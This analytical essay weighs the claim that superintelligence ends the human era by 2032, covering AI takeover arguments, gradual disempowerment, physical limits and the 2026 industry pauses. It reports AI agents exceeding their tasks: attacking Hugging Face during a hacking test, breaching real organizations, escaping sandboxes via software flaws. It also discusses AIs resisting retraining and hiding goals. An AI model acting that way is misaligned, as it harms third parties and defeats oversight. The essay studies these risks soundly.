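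The second step, instrumental convergence, explains why even a dull goal could be dangerous. Suppose a superintelligence's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them to be surer, then build better instruments and count again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using more resources has no downside and the machine has no other goal, it never has a reason to stop. It also has a reason to resist retraining, because a system with new goals would no longer work towards the old ones. This would be a serious problem for developers, who rely on retraining to correct their models.

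Bostrom lists exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or do without more intelligence because it has good advisers. He also concedes that rival superintelligences would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He therefore concludes only that people cannot blithely assume that a superintelligence with an odd goal would leave them alone. The six-year claim is that the machine will take control, which requires a stronger argument.

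### Whether a machine would want control

Yann LeCun thinks this argument wrongly assumes that machines will have human drives. In a 2023 exchange with Miller, he wrote that some humans have a drive to lead and others don't, that few of the smartest scientists want to be leaders, and that AI assistants won't want to take over "unless we build that drive into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued similarly for years that engineers can build intelligence without a desire for dominance, and that people assume the two go together because evolution gave humans both.

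Pinker is right that intelligence and a drive to dominate are separable, and Bostrom makes much the same point in the first step of his argument. But the second step doesn't require such a drive. Bostrom points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, yet most people do it because neglecting it would get in the way of things they care about. A machine could seek control for the same reason.

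Whether an AI would try to take over depends on its circumstances. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* examines what must be true before an attempt is a rational choice for an AI. Among other things, the AI must make plans and see a realistic chance of success. These conditions also explain why LeCun's scientists don't seek power, whatever their temperament. A chemist who wants to cure a disease would gain something from ruling the country, but the attempt would take decades and almost certainly fail, so she stays in the laboratory. Her behaviour is poor evidence about a machine that might be able to take over quickly and with a good chance of success. However, an AI whose goals concern only its current task, and end when the task does, would rarely find a takeover worthwhile.

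Developers could also avoid the problem by building tools, which answer questions but pursue no goals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it entirely plausible that powerful AI would transform civilization while remaining no more able to plot than a search engine. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining intelligence, generality and autonomy, so developers could stay safe by leaving one out. Miller replies, with an argument he takes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, that agents outperform tools and would beat them in any race. Since 2023 the industry has moved the way Gwern expected. The leading laboratories now build and sell agents, and they compete on how long an agent can work alone.

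### Goals that nobody chose

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), try to explain how a machine would acquire a bad goal. Bostrom's argument did not need this explanation. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Lawfare quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The thesis contains no date. If it is true, it establishes the third premise but does not affect the first two.

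Their argument starts from the way engineers make these systems, which they describe as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them until the outputs score well. No one writes a goal into the language model, so whatever it ends up pursuing is a by-product of that process. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that "you don't get what you train for" and drew an analogy with human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily because of what was available, but when people acquired better technology, they invented Oreos. The taste matched what evolution was selecting for only as long as people lacked the power to satisfy it in other ways. He likewise expects that an AI's helpfulness today probably won't carry over once it has far more options.

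Developers of other technologies find such mismatches by trial and error, as when engineers learn from a bridge collapse how to build a better bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this fails for superintelligence because people could not correct the mistakes of the first system able to seize control. Tests on weaker systems don't fully substitute for testing that one. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, adds that nothing makes AI progress stop at human level and that superintelligence is likely to follow quickly. If so, developers may have little time between the last system whose mistakes they can correct and one that can seize control.

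Miller compares humans' position with King Lear's. Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and banishes the one who is honest. The flatterers understand what he wants, as a good language model does, but they don't share his wishes. They change their behaviour only after they have power over him, and he can't test beforehand how they will act in that situation. In Miller's version, an AI that admits to having other interests may lose out to one that conceals them.

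Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a reply from critics at an AI company, criticizes the book for offering parables and analogies instead of the evidence its title promises. The criticism is fair when applied to the strength of the book's conclusion. The food analogy shows that a selection process can produce desires that later diverge from what it selected for, but not that this nearly always happens or that the result would be lethal. Developers can also look for a mismatch, retrain the model and look again, which evolution could not do.

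El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object to a different step. They accept that nobody understands how models reach their answers, but they attribute this to the complexity of the networks and deny that it proves any autonomous strategy. They're right, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require proof. If engineers can't read a system's goals, they can't confirm that the goals are safe, which is reason enough for alarm when they get only one trial. The argument supports a serious risk of losing control much better than a near certainty of it, and it doesn't justify saying that everyone will die.

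### What laboratory agents did in 2026

By the end of 2026 there was some evidence that models do not always stay within the limits their developers set. In July, agents taking OpenAI's test of their hacking ability went beyond the test and attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

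This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents attacked the company apparently because a break-in seemed useful for their task. Nobody had asked them to do it, and they showed no evident wish to dominate anyone. The incident is weaker evidence for strange goals, because the agents were apparently pursuing a high score, which is what training rewards, and they were taking a test that encouraged hacking.

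At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three real organizations during tests that people had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In these cases the human errors matter as much as the models' behaviour. If real containment systems had flaws, a superintelligence could escape without having to defeat a perfect one.

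Britain's AI Security Institute then tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. These results count against the hope that models will become better behaved as they become more capable. But they come from one company's models, and a more capable model can complete attacks that a weaker one would have attempted but failed to carry out.

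In all of these cases a model overreached within a task, and none shows a model hiding a lasting aim of its own from its developers in order to pursue it later. People also noticed what the models had done. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within three days of its end, and within a week OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A week is slow for a company tracing its own software, but a system that people can trace and shut down could not yet take control.

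Developers can catch present models misbehaving, but a superintelligence might predict when it would be caught and behave perfectly until it no longer had to. A clean record would therefore be equally likely from a loyal system and from one that was waiting. The misbehavior recorded in 2026 is more informative because it shows that the best-funded developers in the world cannot yet reliably make their models do only what they are authorized to do. Under the six-year claim, they have until 2032 to learn how.

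### Whether AI could help to align AI

If AI can do research, it can help with alignment research, which could let safety keep pace with capability even in an intelligence explosion. Miller mentions an early success from 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to help explain the inner workings of the much smaller GPT-2. Automated researchers should be especially good at reducing failures that a program can count, such as a model exceeding its instructions, because they can try many remedies and keep those that reduce the count.

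A remedy can lower the count by making the model respect its limits, or merely by making it better at recognizing the tests. Someone has to be able to tell these apart, and that ability is part of what alignment research was supposed to provide. The researchers might also be untrustworthy, since they would be AI systems whose own alignment was in doubt. A laboratory could reduce that worry by using older, weaker models to check newer ones, for as long as the weaker models could follow what the newer ones were doing.

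Miller also thinks AI help could, on balance, lower the chance of survival. His reasons are that the same assistants speed up work on capability, where companies put far more money and talent, and that a superintelligence friendly to people is harder to build than one that need not be friendly. But he allows that AI might turn out to be better at alignment research. He also suggests that a trusted AI, not yet capable of deceiving anyone, might warn its makers in time to make them stop.

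Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, questions whether solving alignment would be enough. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence would give its users power and easier access to dangerous technologies, and he worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If a terrorist killed everyone with the help of an obedient machine, the human era would end without the machine ever taking control. Better alignment would not prevent this kind of extinction, which differs from the one in the third premise.

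### Whether it could win

An AI with strong reasons to seize control would still need the means to do it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls these means a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of the idea. One participant offered the Spanish conquest of the Americas as a precedent, because a few hundred men had twice brought down empires of millions. Others replied that disease explained much of the Spanish victory, and that far more than a few hundred had fought, because many local rebels joined the Spanish. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI would have local allies too. He wrote that it might advise one side in a world war and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

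In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a lead would be decisive without a very sudden change. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. But he accepted that very fast changes, especially surprising ones, could produce a decisive advantage. Laboratories are richer now, and one with a budget of $50 billion would need a 200-fold gain to match Christiano's project after a ten-thousandfold gain.

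Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that arguments like this one confuse intelligence with power. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and people get it mostly from technology and institutions rather than from the biology of their brains. A highly intelligent system could still have no bank account, factory or permission to send email. People can therefore stay in control by limiting AI systems' access, even if they can't limit the systems' capabilities.

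Miller answers with historical precedents in a later essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*. He argues that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take control of resources and institutions. For example, a brilliant adviser with no bank account can become powerful if people with money follow its advice.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about timing than about history. Miller imagines a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each thinking a million times as fast as he did. In one week they would do about 19 billion years of thinking. But a chemical reaction that takes a day would still take a day, and they would need robots or willing people to run it. Miller doubts that this would delay them for long, since he expects companies to give them robots as soon as possible. If he's wrong about the robots, a superintelligence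 that arrived in 2031 might still be building up its physical capabilities when the six years ended.

The point about access holds only as long as people actually restrict access. The Hugging Face agents were supposedly isolated from one another but communicated anyway. Commercial pressure weakens the point even more, because an agent without permission to do anything is worth little to its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but the third premise would be false only if companies and governments also kept refusing to grant that power.

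### Rival systems

If progress is spread over many laboratories, as Hanson expected, coalitions could form against whoever is ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out this objection but argues that a leader could still gain a decisive advantage. Small leads do become worth more when progress is fast. But if software doubled monthly, a two-month lead would bring only a fourfold advantage, which is far from world domination, and the followers would be improving just as fast.

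Rivalry might also lead AIs to police each other. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested a society of many AIs and humans under a kind of constitution. People would be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. The futurist Anders Sandberg gave a similar reason for optimism in 2023, writing that unless takeoff is very fast, there will be many agents of comparable power that depend on the existing economy and don't want to be wiped out.

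But a balance of power among machines need not include people. In Miller's worst case, superintelligences can read each other's workings and people can't read any of them. The machines could then make binding agreements, and they would have reason to leave out partners who couldn't be held to theirs. Having many AIs isn't enough to provide a check either. In the Hugging Face test, about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and it still went ahead. Those agents came from a single developer, so the test doesn't show how competing companies' systems would behave. Rival AIs look like a reasonable defence against one machine seizing everything, but they are a much poorer defence against people gradually becoming irrelevant to a world of competing machines.

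### Losing control without a takeover

That slower process does not require a hostile machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of it in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but it matters more that the systems depend on people. Labour receives about 60 percent of America's national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of its spending. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate.

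If AI replaces that work, the dependence ends. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Strikes would lose their force, and as wages fell, consumers would have less influence over what companies made. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose to those that did not. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but by then companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because all of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

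"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and even get richer, while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Either result would end the human era, though only absolute disempowerment threatens human survival.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that nobody in such scenarios fights back. He finds that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, like similar ones, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organize, and split into opposing camps. He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door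 and people deciding whether to walk through it. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could set off upheavals, which he calls a "social singularity", before any machine is capable of taking over.

Jedlička overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one part of society undermines resistance in the others. That would make resistance difficult, but Jedlička is right that it wouldn't make it negligible. Workers and voters would have the most leverage early on, while the economy still depended on them.

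The dispute matters for the date. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* uses "gradual" to contrast with a sudden takeover, so the process need not be slow. Even so, labour's share of income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. To approach zero by the end of 2032, it would have to fall by about ten percentage points a year, starting now. People could lose control while still earning wages, if executives and officials kept paying humans to supervise machines but stopped overruling the machines. That could happen faster, but if the resistance Jedlička describes delayed it by only a few years, the six-year claim would be false.

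In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from the people who deployed them. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. To control an unwilling superintelligence, people would have to defeat a faster and better strategist, while competition between companies would push them to delegate more to it. His most original claim is that even with perfect alignment, control would be impossible or meaningless because of the difference in speed and complexity between humans and the system.

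To illustrate this, he imagines a chief executive whose company runs fifty times as fast as she does. Her staff put in ten working weeks during one of her working days. If she thinks about a decision for an hour, they wait more than a working week for the answer. She can hold the company back or approve what it proposes, and she will approve if her competitors have stopped holding theirs back. She then keeps her title but no longer makes the decisions. On this view, the committee that rules through an obedient superintelligence in *AI 2027* would not rule for long, and winning the race would only determine whose machine took over.

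The analogy is persuasive about detailed supervision but less so about control in general. Shareholders understand little of what their companies do, yet they control them through a few large decisions and the right to dismiss the management. To do this, they need honest information and managers who will leave when told to. If the machines were aligned in that sense, the slow executive could still set the direction and take back any decision she cared about enough to wait for. So it seems that Aguirre can't set alignment aside as easily as he suggests. He allows that developers might achieve control with formally verified systems, whose good behaviour they could prove mathematically, if they expanded the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care. But he thinks they would have to reverse almost completely how they work now.

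### Whether people would survive

In *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?*, Soares considers whether an AI might let people live after they lost control because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. He thinks a truly indifferent AI would destroy them anyway. Bostrom's reasons apply here: people are made of usable matter, and they might interfere, for example by building a competing superintelligence.

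*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* disputes this, drawing on evolutionary biology and game theory. Powerful groups often settle into arrangements other than conquest, and the essay argues that a misaligned AI would more likely cooperate with people or deliberately avoid them than try to conquer them. The argument is most convincing while people still have something to offer or can still do damage. Both are true when the AI is slightly above human level, but it's hard to see how they would remain true if it were as far above us as we are above mice, which is Chalmers's standard for superintelligence.

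Miller suggests that superintelligences might spare humans despite such a gap because of their relations with each other. He borrows Robin Hanson's observation that people don't murder rich pensioners for their money, even when the pensioners are frail and confused. This is partly because of morality, but also because everyone who owns anything benefits from secure property. Several superintelligences might reason in the same way. Any of them could later become the weakest, so agreeing to rob the weakest party now would set a dangerous precedent. Keeping humans alive would also take only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources.

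The argument fails if one machine eliminates its rivals, or if the machines respect one another's property rights but not people's, much as human societies have rarely let animals own the land they live on. Miller acknowledges both possibilities. He also includes a paragraph on how superintelligences might naturally converge on cooperation with humans, and discloses in a footnote that ChatGPT wrote it.

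He cautiously estimates humanity's overall chance of survival at between 10 and 40 percent, without setting a deadline. He places most of his hope in unaligned machines finding people worth keeping. He gives no calculation for the estimate, so it is best read as the judgment of someone who thinks the danger is great and the arguments are inconclusive.

Miller thinks any people the machines spared might live far better than anyone does now, while the machines controlled most of the available resources. This arrangement would still end the human era if people could not change it.

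## Adoption, physical limits and deliberate slowdowns

The fourth premise of the six-year claim is that nothing delays the end of the human era past December 2032. The length of delay that would make the claim false depends on when the earlier steps happen. Suppose AI matches human researchers in March 2029, takes 35 months to improve a thousandfold, and then takes control at once. It would take control in February 2032, so a one-year delay would make the claim false. If AI instead matches researchers in late 2027, the delay would have to exceed two years.

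### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish intelligence from power, also expect AI to spread slowly. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation (building useful products from the invention) and diffusion (getting people to adopt them). A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, gives an example in which a new language model is the invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is the innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and later adaptation by people and institutions.

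A hospital can't use a better AI model until somebody has built it into a product, tested the product and retrained the staff, and each of these steps takes time. According to an Aalborg University course page, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. They also think existing institutions can keep people in control.

Adoption figures are consistent with this. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, about 60 percent of firms would use it by December 2032. Software shows a similar lag. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan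 reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

The laboratories' revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. This is compatible with slower growth in the share of firms using AI, because revenue also rises when existing users expand their use, as when a software company goes from running ten agents to a thousand.

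Slow adoption matters a great deal for gradual displacement, because a ministry that doesn't use AI can't hand its decisions over to it. If two firms in five still use no AI at the end of 2032, it will be hard to argue that people have gradually lost power. A sudden loss of control requires far less adoption, because an AI that improves itself inside a laboratory needs no users outside it. It would still need access to the outside world to use its abilities, but the 22 percent of American firms that already use AI number more than a million, and access through a few well-placed ones might be enough.

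*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The reply has a point. Electricity spread slowly partly because engineers had to redesign factories around it, and electricity couldn't help with the redesign. AI could do much of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the connecting software and training staff, though the Census figures don't yet show this happening.

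### Chips, power and construction

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Six more years of 77 percent growth would raise that to about $22 trillion in 2032, well over half of the American economy's current annual output. Growth will almost certainly slow before then. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If spending levelled off, the computing power that companies bought each year would grow by only about 41 percent annually.

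Electricity and construction could slow growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the largest AI datacentre in operation in September 2026, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in size every year, it would need the output of about sixty such reactors by September 2032. Companies can spread the load over many sites, but each site needs a grid connection or its own power station.

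Chip factories take even longer to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. If a superintelligence arrived in 2030 and ordered new factories immediately, it could still have very few chips from them by the deadline. It would have to work mainly with hardware that people had already built or planned.

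The effect of a hardware shortage depends on the returns to research. In the model of AI improving itself, a shortage could delay a thousandfold gain by seven years when λ was 0.8, but when λ was 1.2 the gain took less than three years even without new chips.

Some experiments, such as a two-year drug trial, also take a fixed time however fast the machine thinks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so even one of AI's great enthusiasts expects these cures to take until 2031 or later. But waiting for experiments would delay a takeover only if the machine needed new physical science, and it could use hacking and persuasion straight away.

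### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of a coming singularity in economic data. He defined the singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements cascade through the economy. Whether the economy reaches it depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, including workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. As machines get better and more plentiful, capital's share of national income rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

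In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson describes a simulation in which the amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and σ is 1.25. He explains that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital, the input that improves, makes up more and more of the economy.

This can be extremely slow. In a standard model of this type:

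capital's share ÷ labour's share = c · (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity, and c is a constant. The table shows how long it takes for capital to receive 90 percent of income, assuming it starts with 40 percent and labour with 60.

| Growth of effective capital | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 137 years | 55 years |
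| 2.5-fold a year | 14 years | 6 years |

The 2.5-fold rate is the estimated growth of computing power for running AI. Most capital is buildings, roads, vehicles and the like, which improve far more slowly, so the rate in the bottom row is much too fast for the economy as a whole. Only the last figure in that row fits the six-year claim, and that figure is based on the assumptions that all capital improves as fast as AI's computing supply grows and that machines replace workers easily.

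Nordhaus derived six predictions that should hold if a singularity is approaching, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about his paper, reviews them. Growth in productivity and wages should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. The stock of capital was falling slowly relative to output instead of rising, and capital goods outside computing were getting cheaper much more slowly than predicted. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, as predicted, but at the measured rates both trends would still need about a century. Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, and the post puts the singularity no earlier than 2100.

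Nordhaus first published these results in September 2015, revised the paper in January 2017, and published the journal version in 2021, all before ChatGPT existed. Some of the tests would probably give the same result today, since labour still receives about 60 percent of American income. The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s, but they provide little evidence about a system that might take control from inside a few datacentres before it had any effect on national accounts.

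### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that physical production could speed up enormously once AI does all the thinking. They expect this to happen in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A forum version of the paper estimates that individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run organizations would triple output, and about twice as many people would do manual work. Multiplied and rounded down, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

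In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, so the number of robots can grow as a population does. Davidson and Hadshar think the first fully automated factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. On a Forethought podcast, the physicist Damon Binder estimated how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He found that it could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

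| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| World economy, at 3 percent growth a year | 23 years |
| Computing power per dollar | about 2 years |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | a year or less |
| Efficiency of robot technology | 1 to 4 years |
| Number of robots in an automated economy | about a year at first |
| Self-copying nanotechnology | days or weeks, eventually |

Most of these figures are rough estimates, and the last is speculative. Even if they are right, they don't support the six-year claim much. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A laboratory can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to make millions of robots, even from a perfect design. If a superintelligence arrived in January 2031 and doubled the number of robots every year, there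 would be about four times as many robots by the deadline. A thousandfold increase would take until 2041.

A machine that had to replace human workers before it could take control would therefore miss the deadline. But a machine might be able to take control during the first stage, while people were still doing its physical work. Those people could in principle stop working, which would give them some power over the machine if they recognized the danger in time.

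### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also slowed down on purpose in 2026, mostly because their agents had broken into other people's systems.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks, announced in August |
| Anthropic | higher-risk training environments | several weeks, announced in August |
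| OpenAI | training of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 |
| OpenAI | public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no date given |
| Anthropic | pre-training of its next model | at least six weeks, to January 2027 |

OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" so that its safeguards could catch up. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It later said that this pause had not halted all research. A second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI spent part of the second pause having its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws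 before it resumed training. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the company's repairs.

The two training pauses add up to 25 days. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have delayed customers' access for longer, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so shelving a release does little to slow self-improvement.

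Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September essay that companies should deliberately improve their models more slowly, though he added that "progress will still seem fast". He proposed that laboratories admit outside evaluators, companies coordinate their pace, and governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called such agreement between the major laboratories rare, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

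*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this with specific measures on November 30. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. He thinks a complete stop would be neither practical nor desirable, and Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. If they stay there, that could slow its progress more than the six-week delay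 to pre-training does.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when its security is good enough. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and it released new models in September and November as usual. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the post is right that this kind of promise is not binding.

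OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. An enforced limit could keep the second premise from ever coming true. However, the proposed limits would evolve, so they could rise as the models improved.

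### What governments have agreed

No government has ordered the industry to slow down. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so official statements about it usually concern today's systems.

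The United States and China agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let the two governments compare ways of testing models and alert each other to serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

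Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both militaries kept to that, one route to a takeover would be harder. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives no details of the guardrails. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

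Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can manage, because China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view and also notes that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents.

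### Months or years

Competition limits what one company's pause can achieve. If a company three months ahead of its rivals stops for six months, they overtake it after three, and the frontier is delayed by three months at most. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, so a pause by either barely delays the frontier unless the other pauses too. Other companies may not pause. Meta was speeding up as OpenAI announced its August pause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example there, and that this encourages everyone else to race.

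The same reasoning applies between countries. If every American company paused together, the delay would last only until Chinese laboratories caught up. American export controls could make catching up take longer. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on November 16 requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries where Chinese firms might use them in datacentres, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down safely, but it would not make them do so.

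The pauses so far have therefore probably delayed superintelligence by weeks, or by a few months at most. Mandatory waits could delay it longer. If ten generations of models separate an automated researcher from a superintelligence, one for each doubling of capability, and no progress happens during a wait, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than five months in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 20 to 30 months. In the example where superintelligence arrives in February 2032, these longer waits would push it to between October 2033 and August 2034, too late for the six-year claim to hold.

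A faster explosion could still finish before the deadline. If ten doublings would otherwise take six months, starting in March 2029, the same waits would move the end from September 2029 to between May 2031 and March 2032. Both results overstate the delay, since a laboratory would keep working with its older models during each wait. The law would also have to cover every laboratory near the frontier, including those in China, or the first one outside it would determine how fast AI advanced.

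## Whether superintelligence is the greatest challenge humanity has faced

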